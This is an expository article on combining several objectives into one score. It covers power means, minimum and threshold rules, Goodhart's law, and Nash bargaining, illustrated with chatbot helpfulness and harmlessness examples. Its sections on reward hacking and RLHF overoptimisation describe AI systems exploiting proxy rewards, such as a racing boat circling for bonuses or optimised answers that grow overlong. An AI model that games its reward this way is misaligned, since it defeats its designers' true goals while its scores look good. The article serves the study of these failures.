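# Combining several objectives into one score, and how optimisation exploits the combination

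## Several objectives, one score, and Goodhart's law

Multi-objective optimisation is the search for a good option when more than one quantity matters. A hospital wants short waiting times and few complications, and a company that trains a chatbot wants answers that are helpful and harmless. An objective is one of these quantities, expressed as a number where higher is better. One option is rarely best on every objective, so whoever chooses must either rank the objectives by importance or combine their values into a single score. The function that combines them is an aggregation rule, which engineers also call a scalarisation.

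Take a tenant who is looking for a flat, cares about size and quietness, and rates both from 0 to 10.

| Flat | Size | Quietness | Sum | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 8 | 10 | 2 |

The tenant can rule out flat C without an aggregation rule, because B is bigger and just as quiet. A, B and D are all Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other option is better on one objective and at least as good on all the rest. Choosing among them requires an aggregation rule, and the choice depends on the rule. Adding the ratings puts A first, taking the lower of the two puts B first, and adding them with quietness counted double puts D first, with 18 points against 15 for B and 13 for A. The rules differ in their exchange rate, which is how much of one objective they give up for one more unit of another. A plain sum always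 trades one point of size for one point of quietness. Under the lower-of-the-two rule, no gain in size makes up for a loss of quietness once quietness is the weaker rating.

The tenant's true goal is a home to be content in for some years. The ratings are proxies, which are measured quantities that someone optimises in place of the true goal. The size rating comes from the landlord's listing and the quietness rating from a twenty-minute visit, and neither covers damp or the neighbours. This hardly matters when the tenant is choosing among four flats, but it matters a good deal more when there are four thousand.

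### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is later and much broader. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses a definition of intermediate breadth, in which a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. If the proxy then rises while the true goal stagnates or falls, the result is a Goodhart failure. The paper distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

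Random error in the proxy is enough to cause the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. If the proxy equals the true goal plus a random error, selecting for a high proxy also selects for an error in the option's favour. The flat with the best total for size and quietness, for example, probably owes part of its lead to a visit on an unusually quiet afternoon. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that when quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the share of an option's apparent advantage that is real is, on average, Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)). When the two variances are equal and the errors average zero, a flat that scores four points above the mean is on average only two points better than the mean.

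Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest variant to beat, by Bayesian correction. Both can be right, because a tenant who knows how noisy the ratings are can expect less of the top-scoring flat but still can't tell which of two equally noisy ratings was the lucky one. In this simple model, harder selection still helps, though by less than the score suggests. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap between goal and measure, meaning how often very large errors occur. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, under which it does harm. Long-tailed errors favour the strong one.

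In the extremal variant, optimisation selects options outside the range in which the proxy tracked the goal. Among ordinary flats, larger and quieter ones tend to be more comfortable, but the highest-scoring property in the region may be a disused grain store ten kilometres from the nearest shop. *Embedded Agency* notes that this variant is harder to anticipate than the regressional one because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

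The causal variant arises when someone acts on the proxy directly. A tenant who seals the windows of a large flat on a main road raises its quietness rating without changing its size rating, but a high quietness rating no longer indicates a calm street. The adversarial variant involves other people with their own aims. Landlords who know how tenants score flats will count the balcony as floor area and hold viewings on Sunday mornings, when the road is quiet.

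Manheim and Garrabrant work with one metric. They add in a footnote that the use of several metrics "follows similar dynamics", but they don't model that case. Their taxonomy can still cover a bad aggregation rule, because one form of the extremal variant is a simplified relationship that holds in the ordinary range and fails outside it. For example, the sum of a flat's ratings for size and quietness may match the tenant's tastes well among middling flats but badly for an enormous one above a nightclub, even if both ratings are exact.

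### Reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to earn more. Reward hacking is a Goodhart failure in which one policy earns more reward than another but does worse on the true goal. In a well-known example, a boat in a racing game spins in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides the known cases into those where the reward itself is flawed and those where the reward is reasonable but the environment contains a bug or loophole. The boundary is fuzzy because the reward and the environment together specify the task.

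Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the average total reward that policy π earns under the proxy and J₂(π) for what it earns under the true goal. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

that is, if the proxy and the true goal rank some two policies in opposite orders.

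In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its score is the sum of the points for the rooms it cleans. Each clean room is worth one point to the owner. If the proxy gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom but none for the kitchen, it is unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. If the proxy gives a point only for the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more to the owner. Wrong weights can do the same damage as missing rooms. If the proxy gives one point for every room, but the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, it is still unhackable. If the kitchen is really worth 3, however, the robot will rank cleaning the attic and the bedroom, truly worth 2.5, above cleaning the kitchen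 alone.

These safe cases exist because the robot has only eight possible policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that once a system may use any policy, including those that choose actions at random with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. This is because a policy's average reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two such functions order policies differently, they point in different directions, so some small change of policy raises one and lowers the other. A weighted sum with slightly wrong weights is therefore hackable whenever the system can trade one objective for another in small steps. But a slightly wrong single reward is hackable too, so the theorem gives no reason to think several objectives are worse than one.

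The definition is also very strict, as its proposers acknowledge. It covers even behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true value, such as a dishwashing robot that happens to solve climate change, although training on the proxy would hardly ever find it. A hackable reward is therefore far from certain to be hacked in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead defines hacking relative to a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving from which optimisation starts. Under this definition, a proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields a lower true reward than the base policy earned. In a traffic simulation, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes when cars drive as people normally do, but the correlation breaks down once a policy optimises speed alone. This definition fits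 everyday use of the term better because it excludes rewards that were never sensible proxies and does not count merely mediocre results as hacks.

### How a language model learns from a reward

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to score answers. They start with a language model that can already follow instructions. People compare pairs of its answers and mark the better one, and the reward model learns from these comparisons to give each answer a number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) sets out the standard statistical model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer y to answer y′ is 1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))), where r is the score. If y scores one point higher than y′, this probability is about 73 per cent.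 It depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. The scores therefore have no natural zero, which is inconvenient for any aggregation rule that multiplies them.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards answers with high scores. Because the reward model is reliable mainly for the sort of answers it was trained on, developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when both models give every answer the same probability and grows as the trained model favours answers that the starting model would seldom have produced. The quantity that training maximises is the average of

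reward − τ × KL divergence,

where the number τ sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same main title as the survey by Liu and colleagues, reports that most RLHF implementations still use this penalty. The formula is itself a weighted sum of two objectives, a high score and closeness to the starting model, with τ as the exchange rate. So even a system that "optimises one reward" usually optimises a combination.

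For mathematics and code, developers now use automatic checkers as well as human feedback as a source of reward. The checkers test whether an answer is correct, which leaves less room for doubt, but as Liu and colleagues point out, they don't measure tone, safety or helpfulness.

### The overoptimisation curve

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how far they could optimise a language model against a reward model before its answers got worse. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised language models of the GPT-3 family against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model. For the optimisation they used either reinforcement learning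 or best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and only the one with the highest proxy score is kept.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. The gold score followed d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose that formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they then tested it at n = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, and so a gentler decline, and more training comparisons also helped. The size of the language model made little difference to where the peak lay, though the study compared only two sizes.

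They attribute the decline mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. A proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and optimisation then produces answers so long that this is no longer true. Well-behaved regressional noise alone could not explain the fall, since it would only have slowed the rise.

Gao and colleagues found that the drift penalty worked like stopping the training early. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it. Lambert, by contrast, writes that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warned that their finding might depend on the training settings, and one set-up cannot settle the question. Because their gold scores came from a model, they could not measure any gap between the labels and what people really want. They also thought their language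 models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. The fitted constants come from models that are now several generations old, but Lambert's textbook still presents the shape of the curve as a recurring pattern in RLHF training.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked for the curve outside language models. They ran experiments in small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of states, and found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of them. Each proxy was a weighted average of the true reward and a second, randomly drawn reward, so the study can also be read as training on a sum of two objectives of which only one matters. In most cases, optimising that sum did no visible harm. To explain the drop, they describe the possible policies as a many-sided solid. Optimisation moves in the direction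 that raises the proxy fastest until it meets a face of the solid, and then it has to turn. The new direction may still raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. From this they derive a rule for stopping early that provably avoids the drop.

Laidlaw and colleagues kept a penalty, but theirs compares the situations that the trained and base policies reach as well as the actions they take there. The penalty also uses chi-squared divergence instead of KL. It mitigated reward hacking better than the usual penalty in four test settings, one of which was RLHF.

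### Where a combined score can go wrong

A combined score can fail in its inputs, in the rule that combines them, or in the optimiser that uses the score. The tenant's inputs fail if the listing overstates the floor area, the visit falls on a quiet afternoon, or damp was never on the list. The rule can fail even with perfect inputs. If the tenant cannot sleep in a flat with a quietness of 2, a sum that ranks flat A first is the wrong rule, and measuring noise more accurately will not fix it. The optimiser can fail because, unlike a tenant comparing every flat on a finished list, a training algorithm has no list of all its options. It improves its current policy in small steps, and it may raise whichever objective is easier to raise and make no further progress on the other.

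Bad inputs and too much optimisation can also spoil a single objective, and Gao and colleagues' curve is an example of both. But a single objective needs no exchange rate, so any failure peculiar to several objectives must come from the rule that combines them, either directly or through its effect on input errors and on the optimiser's path.

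## Sums, geometric means and minimums as one family of rules

The sum and the lower-of-the-two rule put different flats first, but both belong to one family of averages, the power means. The members of the family differ in a single number p, the exponent, which settles how far a high value on one objective can make up for a low value on another. For positive objective values x₁, …, xₙ and positive weights w₁, …, wₙ that add up to 1, the weighted power mean is

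Mₚ = (w₁x₁ᵖ + … + wₙxₙᵖ)^(1/p).

Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) take this family of rules from the study of fair division, where each objective is one person's welfare, in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. Xiong and Singh (2025) use it to combine the rewards of a language model in *Projection Optimization*. Both papers focus on exponents of 1 or less because larger exponents favour lopsided options. As the exponent approaches infinity, only the highest value counts.

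### From the sum to the minimum

With p = 1 the power mean is the weighted arithmetic mean, and with equal weights it ranks options exactly as the sum does. At p = 0 the formula has no value, because it contains 1/p, but it has a limit as p approaches 0. To find the limit, take the logarithm:

log Mₚ = (1/p) log(w₁x₁ᵖ + … + wₙxₙᵖ).

For p close to 0, xᵖ is approximately 1 + p log x. The weights add up to 1, so the bracket is approximately 1 + p(w₁ log x₁ + … + wₙ log xₙ). The logarithm of 1 plus a small number is approximately that small number, so p cancels against 1/p and leaves

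log M₀ = w₁ log x₁ + … + wₙ log xₙ.

M₀ is therefore the weighted geometric mean, which economists call the Cobb–Douglas function. With equal weights, ranking options by the geometric mean, the product or the sum of the logarithms of their scores gives the same order.

For very negative p, write m for the lowest of the values and take it out of the bracket:

Mₚ = m × (w₁(x₁/m)ᵖ + … + wₙ(xₙ/m)ᵖ)^(1/p).

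Every ratio x/m is at least 1, because m is the lowest value. As p falls towards minus infinity, the ratios above 1 contribute less and less to the sum in the bracket, while the lowest value always contributes its own weight. The bracket therefore stays between that weight and 1, and since 1/p tends to 0, the bracket raised to the power 1/p tends to 1. The limit is therefore m, which does not depend on the weights.

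Suppose a company scores three versions of a chatbot for helpfulness and harmlessness. Version A gets (5, 5), B gets (8, 4) and C gets (12, 1). With equal weights, their power means are as follows.

| Exponent | A (5, 5) | B (8, 4) | C (12, 1) | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic mean, same order as the sum) | 5 | 6 | 6.5 | C |
| 0 (geometric mean, same order as the product) | 5 | 5.66 | 3.46 | B |
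| −1 (harmonic mean) | 5 | 5.33 | 1.85 | B |
| −3 | 5 | 4.85 | 1.26 | A |
| −∞ (minimum) | 5 | 4 | 1 | A |

C scores highest when the exponent is above about 0.8, B when it is between about −2.3 and 0.8, and A when it is below about −2.3. A designer who uses a product has in effect set the exponent to 0, but in this example any exponent in the fairly wide middle range also leads to B.

Network engineers and economists use the same family under other names. Ranking options by Mₚ is equivalent to ranking them by w₁u(x₁) + … + wₙu(xₙ), where α = 1 − p and u(x) = x^(1−α)/(1 − α), or log x when α = 1. Network engineers use this sum to divide bandwidth among users, and call it α-fair, or proportionally fair when α = 1. Economists apply the same u to a gamble, with x as money and the weights as probabilities. They call this constant relative risk aversion, because −x·u″(x)/u′(x) equals α at every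 level of wealth. Mₚ is then the guaranteed payment that a person would value as much as the gamble. An even chance of 12 or 1 is worth 6.5 to someone with α = 0, 3.46 to someone with α = 1, and little more than 1 to someone with a very large α.

### Exchange rates

A small rise in xᵢ raises Mₚ in proportion to wᵢxᵢᵖ⁻¹. If x₂ rises by a small amount, x₁ can therefore fall by

(w₂/w₁) × (x₁/x₂)¹⁻ᵖ

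times that amount before the score drops. This is the exchange rate between the two objectives. For p = 1 the second factor is always 1, so a weighted sum has the same rate everywhere. For lower exponents the rate depends on the ratio of the two values, and more steeply the lower the exponent. With equal weights, version B, whose helpfulness is twice its harmlessness, has a rate of 1 under the sum, 2 under the geometric mean and 4 under the harmonic mean. For version C, where the ratio is 12, the rates are 1, 12 and 144. As p tends to minus infinity, the rate grows without bound if helpfulness is the higher value and shrinks to zero if it is the lower one.

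These rates hold only for small changes, because the ratio shifts as one score is traded for the other. At C, the geometric mean's rate is 12 points of helpfulness per point of harmlessness, but a full extra point of harmlessness offsets a loss of only 6 points of helpfulness, since (6, 2) has the same product as (12, 1).

Changing a weight multiplies the rate at which the score trades one objective for another by the same factor for every option, including those where the favoured objective is already well served. Fan and colleagues open with an imaginary delivery company whose system neglects some districts. When the engineers raise the weights for those districts, the system starts to neglect others. A lower exponent would instead have raised the rate for whichever district was behind at the time.

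The product depends on ratios, so its choice can change when zero moves. If the company adds 100 points to every score, the sum still selects C and the minimum still selects A, but the product switches from B to C because the ratios are now all close to 1. Reward-model scores have no natural zero, so anyone who multiplies them must choose one. A rule can also measure shortfalls from an ideal point. *ParetoChat* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to turn a person's stated wishes into optimisation problems, and tests it on simulated users who minimise the weighted sum of squared shortfalls. Their exchange rate depends on the ratio of the shortfalls, so further gains on an objective matter less as it approaches its ideal value.

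### Which Pareto-optimal options a rule can select

If one option is better than another on some objective and at least as good on the rest, it has the higher power mean for any finite p. Choosing the option with the highest power mean therefore selects only Pareto-optimal options, but it may miss some of them whatever the weights.

Suppose three chatbots are scored on helpfulness and harmlessness. One answers almost anything and scores (10, 1), a moderate one scores (4, 4), and one that refuses almost everything scores (1, 10). If helpfulness has weight w and harmlessness 1 − w, their weighted sums are 1 + 9w, 4 and 10 − 9w. The first and last add up to 11 for every w, so one of them is always at least 5.5, and no weights select the moderate chatbot. As w rises past ½, the choice jumps from the chatbot that refuses almost everything to the one that answers almost anything. The products of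 the two scores are 10, 16 and 10, so maximising the product selects the moderate chatbot.

If the moderate chatbot scores only (3, 3), its product of 9 is below the competing product of 10, and using unequal weights in the geometric mean doesn't make it win. The minimum still selects it, by 3 to 1, and so does the harmonic mean, by 3 to about 1.8.

Maximising a weighted geometric mean is the same as maximising a weighted sum of logarithms, so a plot of the logarithms shows why the geometric mean can select moderate options that a weighted sum of the original scores cannot. In base 10, the extremes (10, 1) and (1, 10) become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the midpoint of the line between them is (0.5, 0.5). The geometric mean can select (4, 4), which becomes (0.60, 0.60) and lies above the line, but not (3, 3), which becomes (0.48, 0.48) and lies below it. On the original scale the midpoint is (5.5,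 5.5), so both options lie below the line and a weighted sum selects neither. Lowering the exponent further allows more of the moderate options to be selected.

*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder, 2026) states two general results for weighted sums. An option that maximises a weighted sum with all weights positive is Pareto-optimal. Conversely, if the achievable values together with everything worse than them form a convex set, every Pareto-optimal option maximises some weighted sum, though some of the weights may be zero. The set is convex if, for each point on the straight line between the values of any two achievable options, some achievable option is at least as good on every objective. *Integral Global Optimality Conditions and an Algorithm for Multiobjective Problems* (2022) credits the weighted-sum method to Gass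 and Saaty in 1955, and *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) cites Koski (1985) and Das and Dennis (1997) for its limits without convexity. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) warns against using linear rules when the shape of the Pareto front (the set of values that the Pareto-optimal options achieve) is unknown, because these rules tend towards extreme solutions.

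Fronts that bend inwards occur in practice. De Weer and colleagues studied topology optimisation, in which software determines where to put material in a structure, and traded off objectives such as low volume, stiffness and low peak stress. They found that a front consists of segments from several families of designs, and that it can break or bend inwards where one family starts to outperform another. Varying the weights in a sum then produced clusters of similar designs with gaps between them. Earlier work had often reported smooth, convex fronts.

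The weighted Chebyshev rule, which *Integral Global Optimality Conditions* credits to Bowman in 1976, has no such gaps. For each objective, it takes the shortfall from a point slightly better than the best achievable value and multiplies it by a weight. It then selects the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. An option is weakly Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other option is better on every objective, if and only if it solves this problem for some positive weights. This holds even without convexity. However, the guarantee covers only weak Pareto optimality, so the rule may return options that are not Pareto-optimal, as the tutorial *Multi-Objective Recommendations* (2021) points out. The plain minimum has the same defect, since it rates (4, 4) and (4, 6) as equal. Fan and colleagues describe the usual fix, which is to break ties by the next-lowest value.

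If the designer rescales the objectives, maximising the minimum can select any option that the Chebyshev rule can. The designer can select an option with values (a, b) by maximising the lower of x₁/a and x₂/b. That option scores 1, and any option that scored more would have to beat it on both objectives. With a = 10 and b = 1, the rule selects (10, 1) over (4, 4). The scaling has to go inside the minimum because the weights of a power mean stop affecting the result in the limit where the mean becomes the minimum.

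### Rules that refuse compensation

Every power mean with an exponent above 0 allows a large enough gain on one objective to offset any loss on another. Designers who want to forbid this for certain objectives have several ways to do so outside the family.

A threshold rule maximises one objective among the options that reach a set level on the others. Engineers call it the ε-constraint method, and De Weer and colleagues give the example of a bridge designed for low weight within limits on rigidity and stability. If the company requires a harmlessness of at least 4 and maximises helpfulness, it gets version B. If it requires 5, it gets A, and if it requires 6, no version qualifies. A threshold rule can select any Pareto-optimal option if the thresholds are set at that option's own values, but a badly chosen threshold may exclude every option or have no effect. *ParetoChat* reproduces a conversation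 in which a user asks for a delivery time of around 30 minutes. The closest solution takes 34 minutes and costs 25,000, while the solution that an equally weighted sum had selected takes 36 minutes and costs 9,000. A strict limit of 30 minutes would presumably have excluded every solution.

The Pascoletti–Serafini method, which De Weer and colleagues recommend for fronts with breaks and inward bends, avoids impossible thresholds. It raises or lowers all the requirements together, in fixed proportions, to the strictest level that some option can still meet. This means maximising the minimum of (xᵢ − aᵢ)/rᵢ, where a is the starting point and r sets the proportions. The method is therefore a minimum rule that measures each objective from aᵢ in units of rᵢ.

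Strict priority, or lexicographic order, selects the best option on the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. The company gets C if helpfulness comes first and A if harmlessness comes first. With finely graded scores, ties are so rare that the lower-ranked objectives hardly ever matter. If helpfulness comes first, an option scoring (12.01, 1) would beat one scoring (12, 11), although the difference in helpfulness may be noise.

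A gate gives credit for a secondary objective only when the primary one is met. Suppose harmlessness is primary, and helpfulness counts only when harmlessness is at least 4. Then A scores 10, B scores 12 and C scores 1. Unlike a threshold, a gate still ranks the options that fail, so a system in training that cannot yet pass can still improve its score. But the score jumps at the gate. An option with (12, 3.9) gets 3.9 points and one with (12, 4) gets 16, so a tiny error in measuring harmlessness can decide the outcome. Whether gates work in training is an empirical question, and depends partly on how often the system passes them at the start.

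### Computing the non-linear rules

Linear rules remain the default for language models. Xiong and Singh found only one earlier work on several rewards that used a non-linear power mean, and *Meta-Aligner* (2026) still defines its combined reward as a weighted sum. One reason is convenience, since a weighted sum of rewards is itself an ordinary reward and every single-objective method applies to it, as Williams (2024) notes in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*. A system trained on such a sum is formally a single-objective system, and only the choice of weights is specific to having several objectives.

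A non-linear rule loses this simplicity because the value of another unit depends on what the system has already collected. Fan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that buys desserts for a household with conflicting tastes. To be fair over time, it has to remember whose favourite it bought last week, and a policy that looks only at the present situation cannot do that. They also prove that it is computationally hard to find a policy with the highest expected geometric mean, or even one that gets arbitrarily close to it. Maximising the geometric mean of the average rewards is much easier.

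Xiong and Singh take the easier version and reduce it to a series of linear problems. They begin with a target set, which contains every combination of average rewards whose power mean is at least some number c. For p ≤ 1 this set is convex. Each round of their method has three steps:

1. Find the point in the target set that is nearest to the average rewards achieved so far.
2. Use the direction towards that point as the weights of a sum, so that the objective furthest behind gets the most weight.
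3. Find the best policy for that weighted sum and add its rewards to the running average.

Suppose the three chatbots score (10, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 10), and the target is at least 5 on each objective. Equal weights produce a tie between the extremes, so suppose the first round selects (10, 1). The nearest point in the target set is (10, 5), so the second round puts all the weight on harmlessness and selects (1, 10). The average is then (5.5, 5.5), which meets the target. The method never selects (4, 4), because no choice of weights gives it the highest weighted sum. It meets the target by mixing the extremes, which is acceptable only if the designer wants a balanced average.

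For language models, the linear step can take very little compute once developers have trained one model for each reward, because changing the weights then requires no new training. With the usual drift penalty, the best policy for a reward r gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(r/τ). If developers raise each model's probabilities to the power of its weight, multiply the results together and rescale, the exponents add up, giving the best policy for the weighted sum.

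Xiong and Singh tried a practical version of their method on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, using seven rounds and pairs of rewards for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. For harmlessness and helpfulness, with p = 0.5 and equal weights, their model ended at a distance of 0.015 from the target set, against 0.078 and 0.103 for two linear methods. Training directly on the power mean, with negative rewards set to zero, did far worse, at 1.314. For harmlessness and humour, their method was barely closer than the better linear method, at 0.720 against 0.723. When the rule was the minimum, their method beat an existing max-min method on the first pair of rewards but lost on the second, where the lower of its two rewards was 1.097, against 1.146 for the existing method. Their method minimises the distance to the target set, so these figures show how well the computation works but not whether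 people would prefer the answers.

Another reduction uses the fact that a weighted average is never below the lowest value and equals it when that value has all the weight. Maximising the minimum is therefore the same as maximising a weighted average under whichever weights make it lowest. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) applies this while a model is writing. The model proposes 16 continuations of 16 tokens (words or parts of words) each, and trained estimators predict how each will turn out on every objective. The algorithm then solves a small convex problem to find the worst-case weights and keeps the continuation with the highest weighted score. This took less than 4.5 per cent longer than the same procedure with fixed weights.

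To compare the methods, Son and colleagues had GPT-4o judge harmlessness and helpfulness separately and counted a win when the lower of an answer's two scores exceeded the lower score of the original model's answer. Their method won 59.1 per cent of the time and equal weights won 57.6 per cent, a small difference for a test on about a thousand prompts. The purpose of using the minimum is clearer in their results on another dataset with five objectives, where equal weights improved the other objectives at the expense of safety, while the worst-case weights raised safety.

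The evidence that the choice of rule matters in training is mixed. *GTAlign* (2025) trained language models on a score for the user's welfare and a score for the model's, and found that a Cobb–Douglas reward gave 7.2 per cent higher social welfare on average than the alternatives, which included a linear combination. This result depends heavily on the measure of social welfare, since a measure that rewards balance will favour a model trained for balance. Williams compared seven rules, including a weighted sum, the minimum, a softened minimum, the median and the geometric mean, on 12 principles such as factuality and conciseness. All seven beat training with a single preference model, but the study trained GPT-2-medium and used GPT-4 to judge the results, and the differences between the rules were indistinguishable from noise. A small, weak model may have had too few distinct options to choose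 from. The principles also overlapped, some strongly, and when the same answers do well on most objectives, any sensible rule will select them.

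## How the rules follow from bargaining and fairness axioms

Experiments have not shown which rule is best, so a designer may prefer to argue from principle. The usual method is to state axioms, conditions that any acceptable rule should meet, and prove which rules meet them all. Economists developed this method for conflicts between people. The product, the minimum and the weighted sum each follow from a short list of axioms, and the lists overlap.

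### Nash's bargaining problem

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two people who can benefit from cooperating in more than one way, such as an employer and a trade union. Neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Each has a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome and values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. Its zero and unit are arbitrary. Nash set each person's zero at the outcome where they don't cooperate, now called the disagreement point, and left the units arbitrary.

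In Nash's example, Bill and Jack can swap belongings but have no money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Under Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack everything except the box, and Jack gives Bill everything except the hat. Bill gains 12 on his own scale and Jack gains 5 on his, so the product is 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4. Their sum would rise from 17 to 18, but their product would fall to 56. The units are arbitrary, so the sum is meaningful only once someone decides how Bill's units compare with Jack's.

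Each possible agreement is a pair of gains, and Nash assumed that these pairs form a bounded, convex set. Convexity is reasonable here because two people can agree to toss a coin between any two bargains. A solution is a rule that selects one point from every such set, and Nash's has four properties:

- Pareto optimality: the selected point is Pareto-optimal.
- Symmetry: if swapping the two people's gains leaves the set unchanged, both gain the same amount.
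- Scale invariance: multiplying all of one person's gains by a positive number does not change which agreement the rule selects.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some agreements become unavailable but the selected one remains, the rule still selects it.

Nash built scale invariance into his definition of utility, while Kıbrıs (2008) lists it as a separate axiom in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*. The symmetry axiom expresses equal bargaining skill. For the last axiom, Nash argued that two people who consider a bargain fair should be willing to agree not to pursue certain other bargains, and that this agreement should not change what they consider fair.

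### Why the axioms force the product

For any such set, let N be the point where the product of the gains is highest. The proof that N must be the solution has four steps.

1. Multiply each person's gains by a constant so that N becomes (1, 1). Scale invariance permits this. Every product changes by the same factor, so (1, 1) still has the highest product.
2. Draw the line on which the two gains add up to 2. No available point lies beyond it. Suppose that a point (a, b) did, so that a + b > 2. By convexity, the two people could then move a small fraction t of the way from (1, 1) towards (a, b), where the product would be 1 + t(a + b − 2) + t²(a − 1)(b − 1). For small t the last term is negligible and the middle one is positive, so the product would exceed 1, which contradicts step 1.
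3. Enclose the set in a large square that has one side on this line and is symmetric between the two people. Symmetry requires equal gains and Pareto optimality requires a point on the line, so the solution for the square is (1, 1).
4. Remove every point of the square that was not in the original set. The point (1, 1) remains, so by independence of irrelevant alternatives it is still the solution. Undoing the rescaling turns it back into N.

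Without symmetry, the other axioms lead to a weighted product, in which each gain has an exponent. Kıbrıs interprets the exponents as bargaining power.

Step 2 needs convexity, and a finite list of options that can't be mixed is not convex. Among three chatbots with scores of (10, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 10), the moderate one has the highest product. Dividing all the scores by 4 moves the moderate chatbot to (1, 1) and the first to (2.5, 0.25), which lies beyond the line because its coordinates add up to 2.75, more than 2.

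### From a single choice to a ranking

In *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, Nakamura and Kaneko (1979) adapted Nash's solution to rank social alternatives. They measured gains from an alternative called the origin, which they assumed to be one of the worst states for everyone, instead of from a disagreement point.

For two people with positive gains, deriving the product rule does not require convexity. Suppose that a ranking does not change when someone rescales one person's gains, and that it ignores who gets which gain. Compare (8, 2) with (4, 4). Halving the first person's gains turns them into (4, 2) and (2, 4), which differ only in who gets what, so they rank equally, and so must the original pairs. The same reasoning works for any two pairs with the same product. If the ranking also puts one option above another whenever it is better for someone and worse for nobody, it must rank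 all pairs by their product. Because this argument does not need convexity, it covers finite lists of chatbots, provided the designer wants a full ranking and accepts the zero point.

Proportional fairness, the network engineers' name for maximising the sum of logarithms, also has a definition in percentages. An allocation x is proportionally fair if, for every other feasible allocation y,

(y₁ − x₁)/x₁ + … + (yₙ − xₙ)/xₙ ≤ 0,

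that is, if no alternative makes the sum of the percentage gains positive, with losses counted as negative. This is the condition in step 2 of Nash's proof. Once x is rescaled to (1, 1), the percentage gains of (a, b) are a − 1 and b − 1, and they add up to at most zero exactly when a + b is at most 2.

The chatbot versions A (5, 5), B (8, 4) and C (12, 1) from the previous section illustrate the condition. Moving from B to A lowers helpfulness by 37.5 per cent and raises harmlessness by 25 per cent. Moving from B to C raises helpfulness by 50 per cent and lowers harmlessness by 75 per cent. The changes sum to a negative number in both cases, so B is proportionally fair. If the options are a fixed list without mixtures, there may be no proportionally fair option. Moving from the moderate chatbot (4, 4) to (10, 1) raises helpfulness by 150 per cent and lowers harmlessness by 75 per cent, so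 the moderate chatbot is not proportionally fair even though it has the highest product.

### Changing the units of one objective

Suppose the company switches to a harmlessness scale with twice as many points. The three versions now score (5, 10), (8, 8) and (12, 2).

| Rule | Choice on the old scale | Choice on the new scale |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | C, with 13 | B, with 16 |
| Product | B, with 32 | B, with 64 |
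| Minimum | A, with 5 | B, with 8 |

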